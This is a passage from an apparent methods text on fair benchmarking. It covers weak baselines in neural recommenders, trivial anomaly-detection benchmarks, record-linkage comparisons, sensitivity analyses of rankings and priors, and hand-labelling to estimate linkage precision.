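### Recommenders that lose to their neighbours

Holte and Hand compared methods in general, while Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, reran experiments from individual papers. They collected 18 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 that used neural networks to recommend a short list of items, such as films, to each user. After asking the developers for any missing code or data and waiting 30 days, they could reproduce seven of the papers.

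They then added simple methods to each experiment. One recommends the most popular items to everybody. Another, item neighbours, recommends items similar to those a user has chosen, and counts two items as similar if mostly the same people chose both. A third follows random paths from a user to the items she chose, then to other people who chose them, then to those people's other items. They tried 35 settings of each tunable simple method on each dataset. For the neural methods, they used the settings the original papers reported as best for the same data.

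The table covers two of the seven methods, CMN and NeuMF. To calculate the score, called the hit rate, the researchers hide one of each user's choices and count how often it appears among the top five recommendations.

| Method and dataset | Neural | Most popular | Item neighbours | Random paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMN, CiteULike | 80.7 | 18.0 | 81.2 | 82.3 |
| CMN, Pinterest | 68.7 | 16.7 | 69.7 | 70.2 |
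| CMN, Epinions | 42.0 | 54.3 | 38.2 | 35.1 |
| NeuMF, Pinterest | 70.2 | 16.6 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| NeuMF, MovieLens | 54.9 | 30.4 | 48.3 | 49.2 |

On Epinions, recommending the same popular items to everyone beat every personalised method. The original CMN paper did not include that baseline. NeuMF clearly beat the simple methods on MovieLens, but a well-tuned linear method from 2011 scored 55.9.

In six of the seven cases, the neural method did not consistently beat the simple ones. Some of the margins are under one point, and comparing a neural method with the best of several baselines gives the baselines a small advantage from luck. This advantage cannot explain the whole result, because several simple methods often beat the same neural method.

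The exception was Mult-VAE, which beat the simple methods by 10 to 20 per cent in every configuration. On Netflix data, it found more of the items that users had chosen than the linear method from 2011 did, but the two were practically equal when the score also depended on how near the top of the list those items appeared.

According to Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, the main cause was weak baselines. Most of the papers gave too little detail about how they had tuned their baselines, and one had copied the settings for two baselines from papers that used other datasets. Others compared a neural method mainly with earlier neural methods. NeuMF had become a common baseline, so a later method could beat it and still perform worse than item-based nearest neighbours.

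They also found plain mistakes. The code for two methods used the test results to determine when to stop training. A third method, SpectralCF, beat the best simple baseline by 50 per cent on the MovieLens data its developers supplied, but the test set was far more skewed towards a few popular films than a random split would be. On new random splits, it did slightly worse than recommending the most popular films.

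An extended study by Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, similarly found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones. The neural methods were all published by 2018, so these results don't show how current recommenders compare with simpler ones. Ritzert's 2026 audit showed that weak baselines have persisted in graph learning.

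### Anomaly detectors and random guesses

Anomaly detection looks for moments when a series of measurements stops behaving normally, for example when a pump in a waterworks fails. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, called a problem trivial if one line of code can solve it with basic operations such as averages and differences. The simplest of their lines flags time t if

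|xₜ − xₜ₋₁| > b,

which means that the value has jumped by more than b. A fuller version raises the threshold when recent jumps have been large or irregular.

On the popular Yahoo benchmark, such lines solved 316 of 367 series (86 per cent), and a threshold on the jump was enough for 193 of them. As with record linkage, the artificial data were easier. The lines solved 272 of the 300 artificial series, but only 44 of the 67 real ones. Some of the remaining series may be impossible to solve because their labels are wrong. One of them contains two almost identical drops, of which only one is labelled an anomaly.

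These lines cannot be compared fairly with an automatic detector, because Wu and Keogh searched for the best thresholds for each series knowing where the anomalies were, which someone monitoring a real pump would not know. The search does show that most of the anomalies stand out so clearly that finding them is poor evidence for a complicated method. Wu and Keogh accept that the complicated methods may still be useful on other data.

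In *Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?*, Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison. Their main simple method uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of sensors that usually rise and fall together. It learns these combinations from normal data, then measures how much of each new reading the combinations fail to reproduce. They compared it with random guessing and with published detectors, most of them neural networks, on data from two water-plant test-beds (SWaT and WADI) and from computer servers (SMD).

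The table shows two versions of the F1 score. The usual version scores each moment separately. The adjusted version, which many papers used, counts an entire anomaly as found if the detector flags any moment in it.

| Method | SWaT, adjusted | SWaT, usual | WADI, adjusted | WADI, usual | SMD, adjusted | SMD, usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.783 | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.080 |
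| Anomaly Transformer | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.560 | 0.209 | 0.923 | 0.426 |
| GDN | 0.866 | 0.810 | 0.767 | 0.347 | 0.929 | 0.526 |
| PCA | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.621 | 0.501 | 0.921 | 0.572 |

Random guessing beat all the real detectors on SWaT and WADI under the adjusted score, because flagging any moment of an anomaly earns credit for the whole anomaly. Suppose anomalies make up 12 per cent of the data, each lasts 500 moments, and a program flags one moment in 100 at random. The program has a 99 per cent chance of hitting each anomaly at least once, and it raises false alarms at only 1 per cent of normal moments. Its adjusted F1 score is therefore about 0.96.

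PCA came first on all three with the usual score. Sarfraz and colleagues also trained a simple linear model to imitate the neural networks. The imitation of GDN scored 0.808 on SWaT and GDN scored 0.810, so GDN's extra complexity did almost nothing to help detect these anomalies.

The broad finding is more reliable than the exact ranking. Each method's score is its best from several ways of scaling its errors, with a threshold chosen on the test data. PCA's lead over GDN on SWaT depends on the scaling. If both had used the one that suited GDN, GDN would have scored 0.810 and PCA 0.756. On a version of WADI with fewer sensors, PCA scored higher under all three scalings. Sarfraz and colleagues consider SWaT too flawed to remain a benchmark, so their results do not rule out that neural networks help with anomalies that these data lack.

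The field has since built better tests, but *PaAno* (2026), which presents a new detector, reports that recent studies have often used flawed datasets and the adjusted score. It uses neither, and instead tests its detector on TSB-AD, a benchmark with corrected labels. Four of its measures do not depend on the choice of a threshold.

### A rule of thumb for RLdata500

One simple rule that is easy to try on the RLdata files links two records if they agree on first name, surname and year of birth. ER-Evaluation's *Source code for er_evaluation.datasets.rldata*, part of a software package for testing record linkage, reports that every link this rule makes in RLdata500 is correct. In RLdata10000 only 70 per cent are, because a larger file contains more strangers who share a name and birth year. The rule also misses any duplicate with an error in one of the three fields, and the package does not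 report how many it misses.

A slightly looser rule avoids most of those misses. *Entity Resolution with Empirically Motivated Priors* (Steorts, 2015) introduced a Bayesian method that compares names letter by letter, and tested it against several alternatives on RLdata500. One was this looser rule, "near-twin" matching, which links two records if they differ in at most one of five fields: first name, surname, and year, month and day of birth.

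| Method | FNR | FDR |
|---|---|---|
| Link only identical records | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Near-twin matching | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Steorts's Bayesian method | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Logistic regression, trained on 10% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Logistic regression, trained on 50% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Linking identical records finds no matches, because every duplicate in the file contains an error. Linking nearly identical records, which a clerk could do by hand, misses four of the 50 true matches and makes no false links. The Bayesian method misses about one and makes about two false links. It therefore makes about three mistakes instead of four, and that difference is too small to show which method is better.

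Logistic regression made fewer errors than the Bayesian method when it was trained on half of the record pairs. Steorts emphasises that the Bayesian method beats logistic regression trained on 10 per cent of the data, but a preliminary filter had left only 99 pairs, so 10 per cent is presumably about ten pairs. Unlike the Bayesian method, logistic regression needs pairs already known to be matches or non-matches, and it was helped by the filter keeping all 50 true matches.

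A second test in the same paper used real data from an Italian household survey, with no names and only broad categories such as education and type of work. Near-twin matching had an FDR of 0.98, so nearly all of its links were wrong, while the Bayesian method had an FDR of 0.36 and an FNR of 0.34. The Bayesian method therefore does have an advantage over near-twin matching, but RLdata500 is too easy to show it.

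### The comparison that was missing

In their 2020 paper on duplicates and population size, Tancredi, Steorts and Liseo didn't compare their model with any other method, so Murray questioned whether the model's good results on RLdata were "much evidence at all". He noted that Steorts's earlier method had an FNR of 0.02 and an FDR of 0.04 on RLdata500, while the new model had 0.015 and 0.08. Both missed about one match, but the new model made about four false links instead of two. Murray also asked how older Bayesian models and the Fellegi–Sunter method would do. The new model offers more, including an estimate of the population size, but he saw little reason to trust that estimate if the links behind it were relatively poor.

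Tancredi and colleagues replied that the methods differ too much for a fair comparison. Steorts's method uses the full text of names, whereas theirs accepts only categories, and the Fellegi–Sunter variants need careful tuning.

They are right that the two pairs of figures are not directly comparable, because their model received names only as Soundex codes. The additional false links could come from the letters lost in that coding rather than from the model, and a difference of about two links is small anyway.

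This is still a reason to run a different comparison rather than none. Near-twin matching can be applied to Soundex codes as well as to names, and it would take seconds on 500 records. If it had made fewer than four or five false links and missed few matches, the model's linkage would have added nothing on this file. If it had made many more false links, Tancredi and colleagues would have had good evidence for their model. The result is hard to guess because the codes correct some typing errors but also make different people look alike.

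The comparison with full names is also useful, provided the authors explain the difference. Someone with a real list usually has the full names and needs to know how much worse the results are without them. The argument about tuning is weak, since the authors' own model also needed a carefully chosen prior.

### Making the comparison fair

First, the methods need to receive the same records, the same fields and the same division into training and test data. When a method needs a different input, researchers can report one comparison on the common input, to test the model, and another with each method's preferred input, to test what a user would get.

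The baseline also needs as much tuning as the new method. That could mean trying the same number of settings or using the same computing time, always without looking at the test data. Skill is harder to equalise. Hand observed that inventors know how to get the best out of their own methods and may not know how to do so with others. For this reason, Friedman tends to ignore the apparent winner of a published comparison and look at how the other methods rank, since the authors have less at stake in those.

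A current baseline matters as much as a simple one. A new recommender may beat a method that recommends the most popular items but still lose to an item-based nearest-neighbour method, or beat NeuMF but lose to a linear method from 2011. The safest comparison includes a trivial method, a well-tuned simple method and the strongest published method.

Readers also need to know how uncertain the difference is. On a test set of 154 Pima women, for example, a lead of three percentage points could easily be luck. Methods that start from random values also need several runs.

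Finally, authors should report the datasets and measures on which the new method loses. Steorts's table for the Italian survey, for example, includes SMERE, an earlier method by Steorts and colleagues, whose FNR of 0.33 and FDR of 0.29 were both slightly better than the new method's. A reader with similar data can see that the older method would do at least as well.

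## How can a sensitivity analysis expose dependence on the benchmark?

A comparison can be fair and still depend on choices that other researchers would have made differently. A sensitivity analysis repeats the comparison under other reasonable choices to measure how much the result changes. Researchers can vary a method's tuning parameters, the datasets they test it on, and how they score and combine the results. Changing any one of these alone can change the result.

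### How many clusters of galaxies?

The galaxy data, the velocities of 82 galaxies, show how much tuning parameters can matter when a method estimates the number of clusters. Like the Pima data, they exist in more than one version. The astronomers who published the velocities in 1986 listed 83. The 1990 paper that introduced them to statisticians omitted the smallest and had a typo in another, and some later authors used that version.

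By 2001, researchers had reached conflicting answers about the number of clusters in the Galaxy data set. *How many data clusters are in the Galaxy data set?* (Grün, Malsiner-Walli and Frühwirth-Schnatter, 2021) describes the statistician M. Aitkin's review of five Bayesian analyses. Some gave overwhelming evidence for three clusters, while others spread their probability over four to nine or concentrated it on seven to nine. Aitkin preferred a non-Bayesian analysis, which supported three clusters of equal width or four of unequal width. He complained that the priors played a major role in the Bayesian results but remained obscure.

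Grün and colleagues tested which parts of the prior were responsible. Their model treats the velocities as a mixture of bell curves, and each curve with at least one galaxy counts as a cluster. They varied five settings and ran all 4 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 384 combinations. The estimated number of clusters ranged from 2 to 20. The table gives the average estimate for each value of each setting.

| Setting | Values tried | Average number of clusters |
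|---|---|---|
| Number of curves expected in advance | 2; 3.2; 10; 15.5 | 4.35; 3.99; 6.00; 6.82 |
| Weight parameter (higher values spread the galaxies more evenly over the curves) | 0.01; 1; 10 | 2.98; 5.56; 7.33 |
| Weight parameter as the number of curves grows | shrinks; stays fixed | 4.70; 5.89 |
| Prior variance of the curves' centres | 6.3; 20; 100; 630 | 5.39; 6.69; 5.20; 3.90 |
| Width setting, C₀ | 0.5; 1; 5; 12.5 | 6.93; 6.21; 4.53; 3.50 |

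The model needs more curves when the width setting, C₀, is small, because narrow curves each cover less of the data. The prior acts as if each curve already contained four galaxies with a variance of C₀/2. Velocities are in thousands of kilometres per second, so a C₀ of 0.5 suggests curves with a standard deviation of 500 km/s, and 12.5 suggests 2,500 km/s.

These averages don't show how the settings interact. With a weight parameter of 0.01 that shrinks as curves are added, the answer is three under nearly every combination of the other settings, and two under the rest. With the parameter fixed at 1, some combinations give as many as 20. An analyst who started with the shrinking weight and changed the other settings one at a time would conclude that they hardly matter. Varying the settings together is therefore safer.

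Grün and colleagues recommend the stable version for finding the minimum number of clusters. Its stability comes largely from the prior, which, before any data, gives a probability of at least 95 per cent to all 82 galaxies forming a single cluster. The estimate is nearly always three despite this prior, which is good evidence for more than one cluster but only weak evidence against more than three. *Loss-based Objective and Penalizing Priors for Model Selection Problems* (2023), a later analysis, also leaves some doubt, reporting three to five clusters under one family of priors and mostly three under another.

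Grün and colleagues also tried the recommended version on artificial data with four true clusters. With 1,000 points from bell-shaped clusters, it nearly always found four, whatever the other settings. With flat clusters, it typically found six or seven, unless the other priors allowed for wide and widely spaced curves. A setting that gives stable answers on one dataset may therefore fail to do so on another.

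The same procedure works for other methods. The analyst lists the settings, chooses a range for each before seeing any results, and includes the values that earlier papers used. A full grid soon becomes too large, since ten settings with four values each have about a million combinations. A random sample can still reveal common problems. If a tenth of all combinations fail, a sample of 50 has a better than 99 per cent chance of including at least one failure.

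Plotting performance against each parameter also helps. According to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a flat curve over a wide range means users will have little trouble choosing a value, while a sharp peak means they may struggle. If the best result is at the edge of the plot, the range tested was probably too narrow.

### How much of a score comes from tuning

In reinforcement learning, programs learn by trial and error, as when a simulated robot earns points for moving forward. Researchers often tune a program separately for each task, called an environment, so a high average score may be weak evidence of how well the program would do with one fixed set of parameters.

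Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to measure this. They first rescale the scores in each environment so that 0 is the 5th percentile of all results there and 1 is the 95th. If Γ(e, h) is the rescaled score of setting h in environment e, and there are n environments, the sensitivity is

Φ = (1/n) Σₑ maxₕ Γ(e, h) − maxₕ (1/n) Σₑ Γ(e, h).

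Sensitivity is the average score with the best setting for each environment minus the average score with the best single setting for all of them. Suppose one setting scores 0.9 and 0.3 in two environments, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. Tuning separately gives an average of 0.85 and the best single setting gives 0.65, so the sensitivity is 0.20.

Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and six variants that rescale some of the quantities it works with. Some of these variants had a reputation for making tuning easier. For each algorithm, the researchers tried 625 combinations of four parameters in five environments, with 200 runs per combination in each environment, or more than four million runs in total.

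No variant both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. Three variants raised both, and in two of those the sensitivity rose by more than the tuned score. The score with a single fixed setting is the tuned score minus the sensitivity, so it fell for these two. They are therefore a better choice than plain PPO only for someone who can tune for each environment instead of using one setting for all five.

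When Adkins and colleagues left out each environment in turn, the variants mostly kept their positions relative to plain PPO. But the five environments are much alike, since in all of them a simulated body learns to move. Adkins and colleagues caution that researchers must recalculate the measure for any other set of environments. They also warn that adding easy environments, where every setting does well, could make an algorithm look less sensitive than it is.

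### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A simple test for dependence on the datasets is to remove each one in turn and recalculate which method wins. Suppose three methods have these percentage accuracies on five datasets.

| Dataset | Method A | Method B | Method C | Best average without this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 84 | 85 | A (83.75) |
| 2 | 81 | 83 | 85 | A (83.5) |
| 3 | 79 | 82 | 66 | C (86.0) |
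| 4 | 80 | 84 | 86 | A (83.75) |
| 5 | 95 | 80 | 88 | B (83.25) |
| Average of all five | 83.0 | 82.6 | 82.0 | |

Method A has the best overall average although it comes last on three of the five datasets. Without dataset 5, A has the worst average and B has the best. Without dataset 3, C has the best. A paper that reported only the overall averages would not show readers that the ranking depends on which datasets are included.

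In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) found similar changes on real benchmarks. SuperGLUE averages a model's scores on eight language tasks. They compared more than 55 models on each of the 70 possible selections of four tasks, and six different models came first at least once. Many of the models were variants of the same basic design, so some of these changes may reflect small chance differences rather than real strengths on particular tasks.

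For the Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, they report four cases in which they left out one task. The overall winner stayed first in two of them. When they left out ListOps, a task about calculations on nested lists, a model from outside the overall top three came first.

When graph researchers changed how they split each dataset into training and test data, the ranking of methods also changed. This related check tests whether a result depends on a lucky split, whereas leaving out datasets tests whether it depends on which ones the researcher chose.

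### Many datasets can still be alike

Leaving out one dataset of five has a large effect partly because there are so few, and a larger collection reduces the influence of each one. In *PMLB*, Olson, La Cava and colleagues (2017) put 165 classification datasets into a common format, then tuned and ran 13 standard methods on all of them. Most of the datasets fell into a handful of types. On many, all the methods scored about the same, so those datasets were of little use for telling the methods apart. On 87 of the 165, the best method reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each class) of at least 0.9.

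The collection also includes parity5, a very small dataset that separates the methods sharply. The answer depends on whether a row of five digits has an odd or even number of ones, so no digit is informative by itself. Methods that treat each digit separately fail, while several that can combine digits do well. An average over 165 datasets would almost completely hide that difference.

*PMLB v1.0* (Romano, Le and colleagues, 2020) added datasets with numerical outcomes, along with notes on each dataset's origin and purpose that help an analyst recognise datasets with a common origin. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmark studies, including PMLB, and counted 254 as alternative versions of other datasets, including 118 from a set of physics equations and 62 from a few artificial functions. It kept only 51 of the 1,053.

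Near-duplicate datasets can make a result look more stable than it is. If 118 datasets in a collection come from the same source, removing one leaves 117 others to support the same method. An analyst should therefore leave out a whole family of related datasets at a time, or give each family the same total weight.

Erickson and colleagues also excluded datasets that were very small, had unsuitable licences, or did not represent a real prediction task. They kept Pima, but it only just met their minimum of 500 training examples, since they train on two thirds of each dataset and two thirds of Pima is 512 women. Pima has much less influence on the result as one of 51 datasets than it would as one of three.

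Even within a carefully chosen collection, methods can rank differently on different kinds of data. TabPFNv2, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from small tables, clearly beat the other methods on the 33 datasets small enough for it. It could not run on the other 18, so its place in the full ranking depended on the score it was given for those.

### Choosing how to keep score

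Erickson and colleagues substituted the results of an untuned random forest, a fairly weak baseline, on the 18 datasets that TabPFNv2 could not handle. TabPFNv2's best version then came eleventh of 44 entries on their main rating, which is based on how often each entry beats the others. But it also had the best score on 11 datasets, more than any other entry, and came first on a measure that gives extra credit for very high ranks. The main rating is more useful to someone who needs one method for tables of every size, while the other two results are more useful to someone with small tables.

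Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured how much such decisions can matter. They reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, using 18 datasets with clinical and molecular measurements. They combined nine selections of datasets, two performance measures, four ways to handle failed runs and four ways to combine results across datasets, which gave 288 analyses that a researcher could defend.

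Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one analysis, and four others came second. The remaining method, Kaplan–Meier, ignores differences between patients but still reached third. Ten methods finished last or nearly last in at least one analysis.

The treatment of failed runs can change how methods rank on the integrated Brier score, one of their performance measures. The score measures error, so lower is better, and random prediction scores 0.25. Suppose one method crashes in 30 per cent of its runs and averages 0.15 in the rest, while another never crashes and scores 0.16. The first method wins if the analyst ignores the crashes, but its score rises to 0.18 and it loses if the analyst counts each crash as a random prediction.

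Few researchers would try all 288 analyses to make their favourite method win, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a more realistic process, in which a researcher makes the four decisions one by one, each time keeping the option that best suits a given method. For 11 of the 13 methods, the resulting rank was the best the method achieved in any analysis, or one place below it. Most methods needed at most two changes from the original analysis.

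The performance measure and the choice of datasets usually had the largest effects, and rankings varied more when there were fewer datasets. Nießl and colleagues warn against applying their exact figures to other studies. Many of the 13 methods performed almost equally well, so small changes in score could produce large changes in rank. Reporting the size of the differences as well as the ranks would make some of this instability look smaller.

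Scoring rules also differ between current benchmarks for AI programs that speed up software. As *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) explains, GSO counts each of its 102 tasks as a success or a failure, so each success adds 0.98 points. SWE-fficiency gives each task a speed ratio, raises any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, and takes the harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the lowest values. If 99 tasks had a ratio of 1 and one had a ratio of 0.001, the overall score would be 0.09.

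Researchers can limit the temptation to choose a favourable analysis by writing down their main analysis and the reasonable alternatives before they see any results. Nießl and colleagues also suggest labelling the methods A, B, C and so on until the study is finished. The researchers then run the alternatives and report how often the main conclusion holds and which decisions change it. Because the analyses share the same data and some are more sensible than others, winning 200 of 288 analyses does not mean that a method has a 69 per cent chance of being the best.

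### Repeating the analysis on the target data

A sensitivity analysis on a benchmark shows where a method is fragile on that data, but not which settings suit other data. For example, Tancredi and colleagues' tests on RLdata500 showed which priors fail on a file with few record errors, but could not show which priors suit a list of war deaths.

The analyst therefore has to repeat the analysis on the target data, with ranges that suit them. For a casualty list, the analyst could run the model with typical error rates of 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 per cent and compare the estimated numbers of deaths. The error rate hardly matters if the estimates run from 5,000 to 5,300. But if they run from 3,000 to 9,000, the number of deaths can't be settled from the records, and any single estimate depends heavily on the prior.

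A narrow range does not prove that the estimate is right, because all the analyses may share the same mistake. For example, if Soundex codes had made two brothers look identical, rerunning the model with full names could reveal the mistake, but varying the error rate would not.

### Reporting a result that does not hold up

When a conclusion changes under reasonable alternatives, the simplest remedy is to make a narrower claim. In the invented example, the authors could write that method A has the highest average accuracy when dataset 5 is included but the lowest when it is left out. They should then investigate how dataset 5 differs from the others. If it is the only one with many missing values, A may be a good choice for such data, and the authors can test that on other datasets with many missing values.

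Authors can report the range of an estimate along with the assumptions that produce it. For the galaxy data, they could report that the number of clusters ranges from 2 to 20 depending on the prior, and is usually three under priors that strongly favour few clusters. This is more useful than an average over all 384 settings, because that average depends on how many settings of each kind the researchers happened to include.

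Authors should keep the analysis they planned as the main one, even if an alternative gives a more attractive result. If they find a good reason to change it, such as an error in the data, they can explain why and report both results. They should also publish the code and the score of every method on every dataset, so that readers can leave out datasets that do not resemble their own.

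## How can a method be evaluated on the data it is meant for?

A sensitivity analysis on the target data shows how far an estimate moves when the settings change, but not which settings give the right answer. Finding those requires comparing the method's output with the truth. A clinic that uses a diabetes predictor can wait a few years and see which patients develop the disease. In record linkage, the true matches usually never become known, because the files share no identity number. Instead, a person usually looks at pairs of records and judges whether they match.

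### Checking a sample of links by hand

Murray wrote in 2020 that the longer he worked on record linkage, the more convinced he became that in every serious application, researchers need to have people label a random sample of the pairs that the method linked.

Most of his advice is about keeping the labels accurate. Reviewers who see only one method's links may come to assume they are correct, so the sample should include pairs that other methods proposed, and reviewers should not know which method proposed each pair. More than one person should judge each pair, and they should be free to answer "unsure". They should also see other records that almost match. For example, two entries for a Maria Lopez who died in the same week look like the same woman until the reviewer sees a third entry that fits the first one better.

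Suppose a method declares 5,000 links, and reviewers find 6 errors in a random sample of 200. The estimated false discovery rate (FDR) is 3 per cent. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95 per cent range of about 1.4 to 6.4 per cent, or 70 to 320 wrong links out of the 5,000. With 24 errors in 800 labels, the range would narrow to 2.0 to 4.4 per cent. The width depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of links, so 200 labels would estimate the FDR about as precisely for five million links.

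Murray adds the condition that the true error rate is low. If 30 per cent of the links were wrong, a sample of 200 would leave a margin of about six percentage points either way, which would still be precise enough to show that the linkage had failed.

Tancredi and colleagues found a few duplicates in their Syrian data but said only that visual inspection might eventually confirm them, which Murray called a missed opportunity.

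### Looking for the matches a method missed

Missed matches are much harder to count. Suppose a file of 10,000 records contains 1,000 true matches and a method finds 950. The other 50 are among nearly 50 million unlinked pairs, so a reviewer who picked unlinked pairs at random would check about a million, on average, to find one missed match. Murray suggests that, instead, analysts can often reason about the false negative rate from plausible levels of duplication within the lists and overlap between them.

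Weighted sampling makes the search more practical. Reviewers check the pairs most likely to be matches at a higher rate, and each label gets a weight that corrects for this, as in the importance sampling that worked well on the Pima posterior. Suppose there are one million unlinked pairs, of which 1,000 look fairly similar. Reviewers label 200 of the similar pairs and 200 of the other 999,000, and find 20 matches in the first group and none in the second. Each labeled pair in the first group represents five similar pairs, so the method missed an estimated 100 matches.

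That estimate relies on dissimilar pairs almost never being matches. Each label in the second group stands for 4,995 pairs, so finding a single match there would have raised the estimate from 100 to about 5,100. This assumption could well fail in the Calgary shelters, where some people apparently gave false details on purpose.

*In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2017) describes a program, OASIS, that chooses which pairs of records a person labels. OASIS groups the pairs by how similar their records are and starts with a guess at the share of matches in each group. It draws a pair, gets a label, updates the guess, and then draws more often from the groups where another label would most reduce the uncertainty of the F1 estimate. In the paper's experiments, about one draw in a thousand was made at random from all the pairs. Because every pair can always be drawn,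 the estimate converges on the true F1 score as labels accumulate.

They tested OASIS on five linkage benchmarks with known answers. Where non-matches outnumbered matches by more than 3,000 to one, it cut the number of labels needed by up to 83 per cent. On a set of citations with only 48 non-matches per match, it had no clear advantage. With random sampling, reviewers often had to label a great many pairs before an F1 score could be calculated, because the score is undefined until the sample includes a true match or a pair declared to be a match.

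The saving in labels assumes a reviewer who never makes mistakes, because the labels came from the benchmarks' own answer keys. It is also measured from a high baseline. One comparison of sampling methods allowed each method 5,000 labels, which is a lot of work for a small research team.

### Why precision looks too high on a labelled subset

Some applications already have labelled records, but even labels from the target data can mislead. By June 2021, 179 studies had cited PatentsView, a public database of American patents, as a source. A patent lists its inventors by name but gives them no ID numbers, so a program has to decide which patents by people with similar names belong to the same inventor. PatentsView's program had scored almost perfectly on labelled files, yet the staff who worked with the data saw more mistakes than those scores implied.

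Binette, York and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms*, traced the gap to how people compute precision, the share of links that are correct. A labelled file typically contains a sample of people with all their records, and precision is usually computed from only the links inside that file. Suppose the sample includes 2 per cent of the population. A correct link joins two records of one person, so it has a 2 per cent chance of being in the file. A false link joins records of two people and appears only if both are in the sample, which has a 0.04 per cent chance. Even if half of all links are false, the file will contain 50 correct links for every false one, and precision will seem to be 98 per cent.

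They demonstrated this on RLdata10000 with a deliberately crude rule, which links two records that agree on year of birth and on any two of first name, surname and day of birth. The rule's true precision is 52 per cent. They drew 200 records at random, added any other records of the same people, and computed the rule's precision on this small file. In 5,000 repetitions, the estimate was usually 100 per cent and always above 80 per cent.

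Their correction needs no extra labels. It counts every link that touches a sampled person, including links to records outside the labelled file. Since the file contains all of that person's records, any link to an outside record must be false. The estimate is

precision = Σᵢ (cᵢ / pᵢ) / Σᵢ ((cᵢ + ½oᵢ) / pᵢ),

where cᵢ is the number of correct links among the records of person i, oᵢ is the number of links from those records to other people, and pᵢ is proportional to the chance of drawing that person. The half is there because every false link involves two people. If the program correctly joins an inventor's three records but adds one record of a namesake, it has made three correct links and three false ones. The usual score for that inventor is 100 per cent. The correction charges half of the false links to the inventor and half to the namesake, and over the two of them precision comes to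 3/(3 + 1.5 + 1.5), or 50 per cent.

In a simulation with patent data, the usual score overstated precision by 10 to 37 percentage points. The corrected scores averaged less than half a point from the true precision, although a single estimate from 100 sampled inventors was typically off by four to six points. Recall, the share of true matches found, needed little correction because found and missed matches both lie within one person's records.

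For the real database, two staff members independently traced all the patents of 100 sampled inventors. Binette and colleagues also reanalysed two older labelled files.

| Labelled data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 inventors, first staff member | 88% | 95% |
| 100 inventors, second staff member | 87% | 96% |
| Israeli inventors, patents up to 1999 | 79% | 94% |
| 95 US inventors, patents up to 2010 | 91% | 91% |

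So between 9 and 21 per cent of the program's links were wrong, although the usual calculation had suggested that almost none were. The staff's figures may still be slightly too favourable, because the staff began with the program's own list of patents for each inventor and accepted it wherever they found no error. Murray wanted to avoid this bias by mixing in candidates from other methods.

The inflated scores can also rank methods in the wrong order. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024) warns that a comparison by F1 on benchmark data may favour one algorithm with high confidence when the other is better in practice. This seems to have happened in a Calgary study by Messier and colleagues, who linked two profiles if their similarity passed a threshold, and tried thresholds of 0.70 and 0.75. On the 1,101 profiles in the hand-labelled groups, the looser threshold had the better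 F1, 97.4 against 94.4, and a precision of 99.9 per cent. They then linked all 235,230 profiles and scored the clusters that contained the labelled people. This time the stricter threshold did better, 94.2 against 89.6, and the looser one had a precision of only 86.4 per cent. The two sets of scores are not quite comparable, because the second is for whole clusters and also reflects the algorithm that formed them. But a large fall in precision is to be expected once the file again includes other people's records.

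### Hand labels against published methods

Economic historians have done some of the most careful labelling. They link old American records to follow people through their lives, and the names in those records are public. Bailey, Cole and colleagues (2020), in *How Well Do Automated Linking Methods Perform?*, took the birth certificates of 42,869 boys from Ohio and North Carolina and looked for the same boys in the 1940 census.

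Two reviewers independently chose a match, or none, from a list of candidates for each boy. If they disagreed, three others reviewed the case. Reviewers trained for about 30 hours and had to reach a correlation of 0.95 with an answer key before they could start. The team then ran published linking methods on the same records. Wherever a method disagreed with the reviewers' choice, two reviewers looked at both links alongside other close candidates, without knowing where each had come from.

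The table compares hand linking with four of the automated results. The last column is the share of all boys whom each method linked and whose links the reviewers did not reject.

| Method | Boys linked | Links judged wrong | Boys linked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand linking | 45% | 4% | 43% |
| Ferrie (uncommon names only) | 28% | 25% | 21% |
| Feigenbaum (trained on some of the hand links) | 52% | 29% | 37% |
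| Abramitzky, Mill and Pérez, strict cut-off | 28% | 15% | 24% |
| The same, looser cut-off | 46% | 37% | 29% |

Reviewers judged 15 to 37 per cent of the links to be wrong across the methods tested. Loosening the cut-off in the last method linked another 18 boys in every hundred, but about 13 of those 18 links were wrong.

These figures assume the reviewers were right. To test this, a team at Brigham Young University traced a sample of the boys with genealogical sources, without seeing the earlier links. This check and a comparison with family trees on a genealogy site put the error rate of the hand links at about 4 per cent, which is too low to account for the results of the automated methods.

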